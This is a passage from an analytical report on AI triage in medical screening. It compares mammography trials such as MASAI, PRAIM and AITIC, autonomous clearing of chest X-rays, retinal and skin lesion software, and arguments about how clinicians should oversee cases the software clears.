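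Better software can remove part of this advantage. PRAIM's AI used earlier images when they were available, yet radiologists still found 20 cancers among the scans it had tagged normal. A programme could also ask women about symptoms and send those who report any to a radiologist, whatever the AI's score.

Assessing single reading requires counting the cancers readers missed as well as those they caught. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI and found that 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. The other 55% had scores of 9 or below and would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rules. If the same share applied in MASAI, about 45 of its 82 interval cancers came from such scans. At the rate seen in the first 80,000 women, single readers would have found about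 48 cancers on these scans over the whole trial.

On this rough estimate, single readers caught about half of the cancers in the scans that only they read, mostly in scans scored 8 or 9, where they also had the AI's marks. The true share may be lower, because the marks and second readings probably prevented some interval cancers in scans scored 10, which would leave a larger proportion of the remaining interval cancers with lower scores. However, no reader could have found the tumours that were not yet visible.

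A newer version of the software gives a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but it doesn't give that score to any more of the interval cancers. Single readers would then have about half as many detectable cancers left to find, so they would have to read about twice as many mammograms to find each one.

### Whether a low score makes readers less careful

In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 scans rated normal in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group's readers would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Automation bias could explain this difference, but it is also at the edge of what chance could produce.

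Other explanations are possible. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious on a scan tagged normal may have switched to her usual software before reporting it, which would have moved some of the detected cancers into the control group. Readers in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% versus 1.1%), so they were not simply accepting the normal tag, but fewer of the recalls led to a biopsy.

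Reading times don't settle the question either. With the AI viewer, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal scans may just be quicker to read, and the researchers could not time readers who used other software.

Lång and colleagues designed MASAI so that the score would influence readers through the prevalence effect. They expected fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and fewer missed cancers on high-scoring ones. This may improve overall accuracy, but it also means that a radiologist needs stronger evidence to contradict a low score.

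Lång and colleagues conclude that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false positives did not increase. This is good evidence that readers did not trust high scores too much. They recalled only 39% of the women with the very highest scores, even though their instructions favoured recall, so they were willing to overrule a high score. But readers who trusted low scores too much would miss cancers, and a count of false positives does not include those.

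Hernström and colleagues warn that radiologists' reliance on AI could grow. The increase in detection was 20% in the first report and 29% in the full trial, and they suggest the difference could reflect radiologists' growing familiarity with the AI and trust in it. Radiologists learned the results of further tests on women they had recalled, which could have strengthened that trust, but they got no such prompt feedback on the low-scoring scans they passed.

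The PRAIM researchers also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This estimate may understate what a reader can add, because it counts only the 20 cancers found by radiologists who were using the AI. Even 36 cancers would have been only about 2% of all those found in the AI group.

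### Routing and AI marks

MASAI and the Danish programme removed the second reader from most scans and also gave the remaining readers AI scores and marks. Removing a reader should not by itself find more cancers than double reading, so the gains probably came from the scores and marks.

A rough calculation suggests that giving low-scoring mammograms one reader instead of two missed about 5 cancers in MASAI. In the Danish data used in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader had a sensitivity of 63.7% and double reading 73.9%, so the second reader accounted for about 14% of the cancers that the pair found. The Norwegian study of software versions implies that about 13% of screen-detected cancers score 9 or below. If a second reader is equally useful at every score, removing her from those scans would miss 14% of 13% of the 262 cancers found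 in MASAI's control group. For the AI group to reach 338, the scores and marks would then have had to help radiologists find about 81 more. Routing might miss more than 5 cancers if the low-scoring ones are the subtle ones for which a second opinion matters most.

Studies that changed only one thing are broadly consistent with this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives the detection rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

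| Study | How it used AI | Detection ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Elias-Cabot | Support for both readers | 1.54 (1.14–2.08) |
| AI-STREAM | Support for a single reader | 1.14 (0.89–1.45) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two readers | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| MASAI | Routing and support together | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |

The largest gain came from a study that kept both readers and gave them AI support, but that study was not randomised and its recall rate also rose by 13%. The programmes used different software and screened different populations, so comparing their ratios would not isolate the effect of routing.

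PRAIM gives more direct evidence, because two radiologists read every scan and the safety net recorded their answers before and after the alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their answer after 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The adjusted gain of 1 cancer per 1,000 women amounts to about 260 cancers in the AI group, so the alerts could account for most of the gain. However, the other reader may already have flagged some of the 204 cancers. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

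The alerts in PRAIM also led radiologists to cancers they had first missed, about ten times as many as they found on scans the AI had wrongly tagged normal.

The Danish researchers wrote in their paper, quoted by AuntMinnie, that they aim to measure the effects of AI routing, AI support and access to earlier images separately. Testing whether a low score weakens the reader's check would require another experiment, in which randomly chosen single readers did not see the score. At the Danish rate of one cancer per 3,800 low-risk scans, the experiment would need about 180,000 low-risk scans in each group to reliably detect a halving of that rate.

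## Trials and services in which no expert sees the cleared cases

AITIC, a Spanish trial that Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested a strategy in which software alone clears the low-risk mammograms, whereas MASAI and PRAIM had a radiologist read every scan. Some services that screen for diabetic eye disease or assess suspected skin cancer already let software clear patients without a specialist, and one product has European certification to do the same for chest X-rays.

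### The Spanish trial

AITIC ran in Córdoba's public screening programme between March 2022 and January 2024. Of the 31,301 women who took part, 17,333 had ordinary mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. Transpara, the software that MASAI also used, scored every scan from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, scans scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* compares the results with those of ordinary double reading:

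| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a detection rate up to 5% lower than with double reading and a recall rate up to 5% higher. Detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the limit. Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6% for the increase in recalls, entirely above the 5% limit.

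The prevalence effect may explain some of the extra recalls. Under the AI strategy, radiologists read scans from 11,384 women and recalled about 15% of them. At least 21 in every 1,000 of these women had cancer, compared with about 8 in every 1,000 in the whole trial. But the radiologists could also see the AI's marks, and the trial can't separate the two influences.

### Cancers on the cleared scans

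Every woman's scan went through both strategies. Two radiologists working without AI read the 19,917 scans that the AI strategy counted as normal, as they would in usual practice, so no woman depended on the software's clearance. This also let the researchers count the cancers that people found on the cleared scans, which totaled 11.

Of the 252 cancers found, both strategies found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and double reading alone found 24. Those 24 were the 11 on cleared scans and 13 that radiologists missed when reading with AI support. On the scans that people still read, AI support therefore led to 41 more cancers being found than double reading, while clearing the other scans led to 11 being missed.

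*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. It omits the other 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed. It also weighs the losses from clearing scans against gains from AI support, which a programme could have without clearing any scans. If the programme had kept the AI-supported readings and added ordinary double reading of the low-scoring scans, it would have found 239 cancers. Finding the 11 extra cancers would have taken 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer.

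The results differed between the two types of scan. The number of cleared scans in each column follows from the reported reductions in workload:

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Scans cleared | About 10,760 | About 9,150 |
| Cancers radiologists found on cleared scans | 2 | 9 |
| Cleared scans per cancer found | About 5,400 | About 1,000 |
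| Change in detection | 1.6 more per 1,000 | Stable |
| Change in recall rate | Up 1.3 points | Stable |

The mammography figure is close to the one in MASAI, where single readers found one cancer for every 5,100 scans scoring 1 to 7. Radiologists found cancers on the cleared tomosynthesis scans about five times as often. Both rates are imprecise, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the programme assigned women to the two types of scan at random, so differences between the women probably don't explain the gap. The software may be weaker on tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see more in the extra images.

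The "stable" detection rate in tomosynthesis also combines gains and losses. The AI strategy found about two more cancers than double reading, which means that AI support added about 11 and clearing cases without an expert lost nine. A programme that looked only at its detection rate would see no change, although it would now miss some cancers that double reading would have found.

### What the trial could not count

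The 11 cancers are a minimum, because the radiologists who read the cleared scans could miss cancers too. In 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two readers had flagged the cancer, so a single reader checking all 19,917 scans would have found about six. If the two readers were equally good and made independent errors, each found only about a sixth of the detectable cancers. This estimate is uncertain because both readers flagged only one of the same cancers, but it is similar to the 15% that Norwegian radiologists had caught in Hovda and colleagues' replay.

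Interval cancers would help to show how many more cancers were missed, but OncoDaily notes that the paired design could not assess them as an outcome. Each woman had both kinds of reading, so a cancer found by either strategy was diagnosed at screening. Any interval cancer would therefore have been missed by both strategies and could not show which was better. Counting how many of these cancers had low scores, as Hovda and colleagues did, would still be useful.

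The trial also did not test a service that works without the usual readers. During the trial, the programme's radiologists continued to read normal scans, which may have helped them keep their sense of what normal looks like. The trial excluded women with breast implants and women with signs or symptoms of cancer, so its results don't show whether software could safely clear their scans.

No regulator had approved this use of Transpara when the results came out. ScreenPoint Medical states that its American clearance and European certificate cover the software as an aid to physicians, not for autonomous use. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that the researchers want further studies of the legal and safety questions and of how well AI performs on tomosynthesis.

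### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for adult chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains that the software reports and signs off these X-rays without a radiologist. The others go to radiologists with suspected findings marked. ChestLink received European certification in 2022 as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class.

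Before a hospital lets ChestLink work alone, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays and reports, which may cover a couple of years. This shows what share of the normal X-rays the software can identify with high certainty. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink could take over 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

An earlier Danish test found a smaller share. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that ChestLink cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the test. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, according to a review of 11 studies by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The review gives the numbers needed to compare this test with larger studies of other software:

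| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Abnormal per 1,000 cleared | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (ChestLink) | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 77 | 99.1% |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 50 | 97.6% |
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 0.8 | 96.2% |
| Indian study | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| Moscow screening | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.9 | 99.9% |

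ChestLink had one of the highest sensitivities, yet about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because 72% of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays but had one of the lowest miss rates per cleared X-ray, because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal. A regulator that set a limit on only one of these figures could approve a system that does badly on the other.

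In the Danish test, radiologists' original hospital reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, far fewer than ChestLink flagged. By that measure, having radiologists read the cleared X-rays as usual would be a weak check, although the figures don't show how many of ChestLink's 10 missed cases the reports had caught.

The Moscow study is the most relevant to routine care because the software worked on X-rays as they arrived, but its sensitivity of 99.9% is hard to accept. The review lists no false positives, so all of the roughly 260,000 X-rays the software held back counted as abnormal. That is 45% of the total, whereas Vasilev and colleagues put the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. If that range applied in Moscow, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 95% to 99.7%. The review rates the Moscow study, which Vasilev also led, as having a low risk of bias.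 It calls such systems ready for clinical use but rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

Clearing X-rays this way cut costs in Moscow by 43.7%. To remove the remaining serious errors, Vasilev and colleagues propose that two AI products examine each X-ray, and that it be cleared only if both find it normal. This would still cut costs by 40.4%. But the photograph experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that two AI products may share more mistakes than a product and a person do, so a human reader might catch some errors that a second product would miss.

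British hospitals can't use ChestLink in this way because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They also point out that a normal image may not settle the clinical question. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal, and software given only the image can't take the smoking history and symptoms into account.

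Nash and colleagues note that hospitals usually monitor reporting quality through discrepancy audits, which are impossible when no radiologist writes a report. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the cleared X-rays. They also worry that radiologists who see only abnormal cases may lose their sense of what is normal, and suggest putting some normal X-rays back on the radiologists' lists. The same random selection could serve both purposes, and trainees could learn from it too.

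### Photographs of the retina

People with diabetes need regular photographs of the retina because high blood sugar can damage it long before they notice any loss of sight. In Scotland, software called iGradingM grades these photographs first. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) explains that the software sends a patient's images to a human grader if they show any sign of diabetic damage or are too poor to assess. No human grader has to look at the rest. Portugal also uses software for first grading.

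The Scottish cut-off is cautious because it sends even mild damage to human graders, although most people with mild damage need only return for their next screening. The graders therefore see many images that lead to no treatment, but a patient with serious disease goes unseen by a human only if the software finds no damage at all.

In England, people still grade every set of images. A second grader sees everything that the first grader called abnormal or could not assess, along with a random 10% of the images called normal. A 2024 proposal would replace the first grader with software and keep the 10% sample. This audit would directly catch only about a tenth of the software's misses, but it would run continuously and include images that the software had rated with complete confidence.

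The review for the committee examined seven studies that compared commercial products with human graders. Only one, from England, reported results by severity of disease, age and ethnic group. In that study, three products matched human graders' sensitivity for disease that needs referral, including across age and ethnic groups, but all three had lower specificity. The review suggests measuring how second graders respond to the extra referrals, since more false alarms could change how they work.

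Ophthalmology Breaking News' *First-of-Its-Kind Platform Evaluates AI Fairness and Accuracy in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* makes more confident claims, reporting accuracies of 95.8% to 99.5% for the most advanced disease and describing performance as consistent across ethnic groups. The committee still warns that some products may perform differently by age or ethnicity, so a good result for one product is not enough to approve another.

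As of May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading in Britain. According to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the new evidence supports testing the better products in real NHS services. The review found that some products met the committee's criteria for accuracy, but none had enough evidence on patient outcomes or value for money. The committee took comments on these findings until August 2026.

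Waiting for a human grader can harm patients. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. With AI-supported screening, 35.9% of those who needed a specialist saw one within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% with ordinary screening. The software gave results at once, so staff could advise patients before they left, whereas patients who had ordinary screening often waited weeks for a phone call. A service could still give immediate results and check cleared cases by having a person read a sample afterwards.

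### Suspected skin cancer

In England, general practitioners refer patients with suspicious skin lesions to an urgent hospital pathway. Only about 6% of these patients have skin cancer. Some hospitals use DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics, to assess close-up photographs of the lesions. If DERM classifies a lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review. Discharged patients are told to seek help if the lesion changes. If DERM flags a lesion as possibly cancerous or precancerous, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

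NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS, allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). It recommends regular monitoring of the software's performance and review by a health professional for every patient with black or brown skin. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged.

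NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent. It advises hospitals to consider having a clinician read the cases a second time at first, and says they can move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the system works locally. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* lists 25 NHS partners that use the software, though some still have clinicians check its discharges.

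NICE cites company data in which DERM detected 97% of skin cancers and 95% of melanomas. NICE's external assessors estimate that if DERM's sensitivity for cancer were 95%, a clinician's review could raise it to about 98%, catching about three in five of the cancers that DERM would have discharged. But checking also removes much of the time saving. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM had proposed.

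The independent study *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at one trust in north-west England, starting in November 2024. A dermatologist reviewed every discharge DERM proposed. Excluding photographs that DERM could not assess, reviewers looked at 311 lesions, agreed to discharge 231 and called in the patients with the other 80. Biopsies found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign: three basal cell carcinomas, which seldom spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can.

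DERM had also labelled three other cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as probable precancerous patches. Those patients saw a dermatologist under the trust's rules, but a hospital that gave such patches low priority might have found the melanoma much later. The seven errors gave DERM a sensitivity of 95.3% among lesions that had a biopsy. The reviewers discharged 231 patients without a biopsy, so the study can't show whether some of them also had cancer.

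Checking finds cancer far more often here than in breast screening. Reviewers found one cancer for every 78 of these lesions, compared with one for every 1,800 cleared scans in AITIC. NICE gives the price of a second reading by the company's own dermatologists as £17. At that price, the readings would cost about £1,300 for each cancer found, before the cost of 20 extra appointments.

Skin Analytics estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save the equivalent of about 900 dermatologist appointments by using DERM without a second reading. At the rate in Earnshaw and colleagues' study, the trust would also discharge about 33 people with cancer. That figure is based on four cases, so the true number could easily be half or twice as large. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. A hospital short of dermatologists might reasonably disagree,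 because it could use those 900 appointments to diagnose other patients sooner.

Once a hospital moves to autonomous use, it loses the routine check that found those four cancers. NICE's recommendations require monitoring but do not require a clinician to review a random sample of discharges. A hospital that relied on returning patients to reveal errors would learn of them late and might never connect some of them with the software.

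The American regulator has approved a more limited role for DermaSensor, another skin cancer device. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* explains that physicians who are not dermatologists use its result alongside the patient's history and their own examination. In the main trial, the device flagged 95.5% of cancers but cleared only 20.7% of harmless lesions. A physician who disagrees with a negative result can still refer the patient.

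### What a fixed threshold costs

All these systems clear cases by a fixed cut-off instead of learning where the expert does better. AITIC gives some idea of the drawback. It used the same cut-off for mammography and tomosynthesis, although radiologists found far more cancers per reading on the cleared tomosynthesis scans. Double reading of those scans took about 18,300 readings and found nine cancers, or one for every 2,000 readings. Double reading of the cleared mammograms took about 21,500 readings and found two, or one for every 10,800.

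Suppose a programme would accept up to 5,000 extra readings to find one more cancer. A rule learned from these results would clear the mammograms and send the tomosynthesis scans to radiologists. It would have reduced the workload by about 34% instead of 64% and found nine of the 11 cancers that the fixed cut-off missed. A rule that also used each scan's score might have found most of them with fewer readings. This calculation ignores false alarms and tests the rule on the same cases used to fit it, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a new group of women.

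A learned rule could also have changed who decides the higher-scoring scans. AITIC sent all of them to two radiologists, whether or not a second reader was likely to add anything. CoDoC searches for high scores at which the model's answer is at least as good as the clinician's.

Hospitals using DERM send patients with black or brown skin for human review because there is little evidence about the software's accuracy on darker skin. But NICE also records the company's argument that clinicians are less accurate on darker skin, and Madras and colleagues warned against passing on every uncertain case in that situation. A learned rule would compare the software's accuracy with the clinicians', but it would have very few cases to learn from, because less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in Britain are in Black and Asian people. Until there are more cases, a fixed rule that adds a second opinion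 is easier to defend than an estimate based on so few cancers.

Fixed thresholds also have practical advantages. A regulator can test one version of the software at one setting, and the setting doesn't depend on which clinicians work at a hospital. A learned rule also needs data on how well experts do on the cases it might clear. AITIC collected such data because radiologists read every case. Oxipit's trial run on a hospital's past X-rays comes close to providing such data, but a learned rule would also need correct diagnoses from a source other than the old reports.

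A service that has stopped reading its cleared cases no longer collects such data, but it could still collect some by re-reading a random sample of those cases, as the English eye programme does.

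## Arguments and laws about the expert's role as a check

Researchers and doctors who accept the same trial results still disagree about whether a person should look at every case. Some want to divide the work between doctors and AI, while others want a clinician to work with the AI on every patient. A middle group would let software clear cases on its own, as long as experts supervise it.

### The case for dividing the work

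In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, published an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They argued against the usual arrangement, in which a radiologist reads each scan with the AI's findings beside it. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes their reason, that merging the two efforts can lead to automation neglect (discounting correct AI findings) as well as automation bias (accepting incorrect ones).

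Their remedy is role separation, which gives doctors and AI separate tasks or separate cases. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes three models:

| Model | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI does the first part of the work, such as gathering the patient's background from health records, and a radiologist then interprets the scan | Chest X-rays taken overnight at a trauma centre |
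| Doctor first | A radiologist starts the diagnosis, and AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up | Teaching junior doctors |
| Case allocation | AI decides some cases, radiologists decide others, and they handle the rest together | AI clears normal screening results and passes on the abnormal ones |

Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer case allocation to other forms of role separation. They describe three versions of it, in which AI rules out normal cases, the patient's risk determines who reads the scan, or the complexity of the case does. AITIC tested whether AI could rule out normal cases. Allocation by risk resembles MASAI, where a radiologist still read every scan, so a hospital could adopt role separation and still have a person look at everything. Learning to defer is closest to allocation by complexity,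 although it compares the expert's likely accuracy with the model's instead of measuring how complex a case is.

Rajpurkar and Topol argue that before adopting AI systems, hospitals should run pilots in real clinics, measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patients' later outcomes, and publish the results. They also want AI systems to earn a clinical certificate, perhaps from independent bodies, because the FDA's safety review doesn't cover how software fits into a hospital's work. For cases the AI clears, the later outcomes matter most and take longest to measure. A six-month pilot in breast screening could show how much reading time the software saved, but most interval cancers would not yet have appeared.

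A radiologist could avoid much automation bias by recording her opinion before she sees the AI's, so the evidence of bias supports delaying the AI's advice rather than taking radiologists off some cases. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a tool that compares the radiologist's report with the AI's findings and alerts her only when they differ. She may still reject a correct alert, but because she has read the scan without the AI's advice, she can catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

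This arrangement saves no reading time, and saving that time is the stronger argument for dividing cases. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, dividing statements between people and AI was also slightly more accurate than sharing every statement.

Rajpurkar expects the argument to change as AI does. *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025) reports his view that the evidence on bias comes from narrow tools, which typically look for a single finding. He thinks systems that detect many conditions at once might work with radiologists in new ways. He co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which is developing such systems, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use them.

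### The case for a clinician on every patient

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a Northwestern University laboratory, takes the opposing view that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors". It argues that AI is better at recalling guidelines, finding patterns in large datasets and paying steady attention to routine work, while clinicians understand a patient's circumstances, can use judgment in unprecedented cases and answer for decisions that affect people's lives.

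One of its examples is AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. AMIE did better than primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation, but the test involved no real patients. AMIE cannot order tests or take responsibility for a diagnosis. These limits restrict what a hospital can hand over, but they don't show that a doctor reading beside an AI would catch its mistakes.

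Some of the other evidence in the commentary fits role separation at least as well. Stanford researchers built a diagnostic system from the AI agents that did best on each step. It was right on 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system of individually weaker agents that worked together better. This suggests that a good radiologist and a good AI could also work badly together. The commentary also cites a 2024 study in which high-performing clinicians' accuracy fell by almost 50% with AI support, because they gave up correct judgments when the AI disagreed. The clearest successes in the commentary involve paperwork. Clinicians who used the note-taking software Abridge, for example, spent 43% less time on documentation. Rajpurkar and Topol's doctor-first model would allow the same use.

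There is better evidence that doctors and AI can improve diagnosis together. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. With AI assistance, their sensitivity for significant cancers rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. But these averages don't show how often the readers corrected the AI.

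Even supporters of teamwork between experts and AI make exceptions. *Beyond autonomy* accepts autonomous AI for low-risk, high-volume classification, such as ChestLink's reporting of normal chest X-rays. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls final supervision by a radiologist indispensable in all AI-supported work, but accepts that highly automated triage may filter out clear-cut cases if experts receive all the borderline ones.

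The disagreement is therefore largely about which cases are clear-cut, and in a system that clears scans by score, the model's score determines this. Even if every borderline case goes to an expert, the expert will not see a cancer that the model has confidently scored as normal.

### Whether a person on every case is a check

A radiologist who reads every scan may still fail to check the AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was correct and 20% when its advice was misleading. Experts generally resist bad advice better than trainees do, but when the AI wrongly suggested downgrading a finding that a reader had got right, experts were as easily misled as everyone else. A low AI score on a scan with a visible tumour amounts to similar advice. In another randomised study, biased AI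 predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explaining the predictions to the clinicians didn't help.

Even so, radiologists do catch some of the AI's errors. In the MASAI, Danish and PRAIM studies, they found 40 cancers on scans the AI had rated as low risk.

Orenstein also interviewed Nina Kottler, a senior doctor for clinical AI at Radiology Partners, who recommends that the AI's findings be overseen by specialists who can interpret the images independently. Specialists need that ability, but they may not use it if they see the AI's answer first.

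### Supervising the system instead of each case

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist whom Orenstein interviewed, thinks AI may do best without any human oversight on screening scans that are almost certainly normal, but that people should judge its findings in detection and triage. In The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, the researcher Verboom predicts that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist having seen their mammograms. She says this will require quality control and a measure of the AI's uncertainty, and that screening has not reached that point. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* suggests that radiologists may come to manage several AI models and assess their outputs.

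A full version of this position would let experts decide which cases the system may keep, audit a sample of those cases, and withdraw the system if it performed badly.

*Triage with AI* describes the right method for choosing the threshold as unclear and proposes a framework, using 114,229 screening mammograms and Mirai, an open-source model. The framework's measures include the share of the caseload that a threshold removes and the false omission rate, which is the share of cleared scans that turn out to be from patients with cancer.

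Kottler points out that a negative result is more reliable where disease is rare, which seems to favour automatic clearance in screening. But if 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer, software that cleared half of all scans at random would be correct for 99.5% of the women it cleared and still miss half of the cancers.

Control over the system protects future patients better than it protects the patient whose scan the software has just cleared. In the earlier example, a programme cleared 70,000 women, 70 of whom had cancer. An audit of 5% of those scans would cover 3,500 women, and even a perfect auditor would find only three or four of the cancers. The programme could send more scans to radiologists in future, but more than 60 women with cancer would already have had a normal result.

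The audit could still help some patients whose cancers were missed. If those cancers came mostly from one scanner, radiologists could read all the cleared scans from that machine. They might find the remaining cancers within weeks instead of at the next screening round. This works only when the errors have a recognisable pattern and the programme has enough readers to act on it.

Rare faults are harder to find by auditing a sample. If a fault made the software miss 20 cancers among the 70,000 cleared scans, a 5% audit would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. A radiologist who read everything would at least see all 20 scans.

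Accountability doesn't require a doctor to read every scan, though supporters of the teammate view tend to assume it does. A radiologist can't reasonably answer for a scan she never saw, but a hospital can make someone answerable for the threshold, the size of the audit and the decision to keep using the software. That person must also be able to stop its use. If a programme had cut its staff to match the reduction in readings in AITIC, withdrawing the software would nearly triple the number of readings, and the programme might not have enough radiologists to do them.

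Supervision also depends on experts keeping their skills. The main concern in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* is trainees, who may not learn to search an image properly if software points out the abnormalities first. The paper also suggests that experienced radiologists could lose confidence in their own reading. These are reasonable predictions, but the experiments behind them measured how people respond to bad advice, not whether they lose skill after months of reading only selected cases.

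### Finding a reason to override the AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange offers a way to judge these positions. Lange starts from preemptionism, the view that a reliable authority's judgment should replace your own reasons instead of adding to them. The main argument for this view is that if an AI is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion into its answer will tend to make the result worse.

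Learning to defer applies the same principle in both directions, using only the expert's answer on deferred cases and only the model's on the rest. On the clear scans in the earlier example, the track-record argument is correct as far as it goes, since an expert who overruled the model whenever she disagreed with it would add about four errors for each one she fixed.

Lange objects that even a reliable authority may not have considered everything the user knows. The problem is worse with AI, because people who see its good record may assume it has taken their information into account. A human expert who is mistaken may hesitate or give an obviously wrong reason, but an AI often gives no such sign. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained answer also loses her basis for judging whether that answer makes sense.

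In Lange's alternative, the AI's output is one reason among others. When the AI has a well-established advantage, the user accepts its answer by default but withholds or revisits that acceptance on any of four grounds. Someone who supervises the system without seeing the patient's case could supply only some of them:

| Ground for not accepting the AI's answer | What it would take in a screening programme |
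|---|---|
| The case is outside the area in which the AI was validated | A rule that sends certain cases to people, such as scans from an untested machine |
| The AI shows bias or repeated errors | Audits and records of later diagnoses |
| An equally reliable person or AI disagrees | Another reading of the same scan |
| The user has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider | Someone who knows about this patient |

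A second AI product and a questionnaire about symptoms, both mentioned earlier, can partly make up for the missing expert, but such measures work only for problems that someone has foreseen. The programme can write a rule for machines known to be untested, but not for an artefact that no one has seen before. A questionnaire also cannot replace a radiologist who notices a small shadow that was absent two years ago.

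Lange argues that this need to look for reasons justifies human oversight without appealing to accountability or any other moral value. The argument assumes that the user sees the AI's answer. When a system clears a scan that no human has read, the lack of an objection may only mean that nobody looked for one. Lange's rule also doesn't specify how hard a user must look before accepting the AI's answer.

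Lange argues that an AI should be treated as an authority only if it has shown sustained accuracy in its field and users can keep checking its reliability and detect when one of the four grounds applies. Lange expects few current systems to meet these conditions, but thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results. A service that cleared scans without an audit would fail the condition on reliability checks. With an audit, it could meet that condition, but it would still need a way to gather information about individual patients.

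### What patients want

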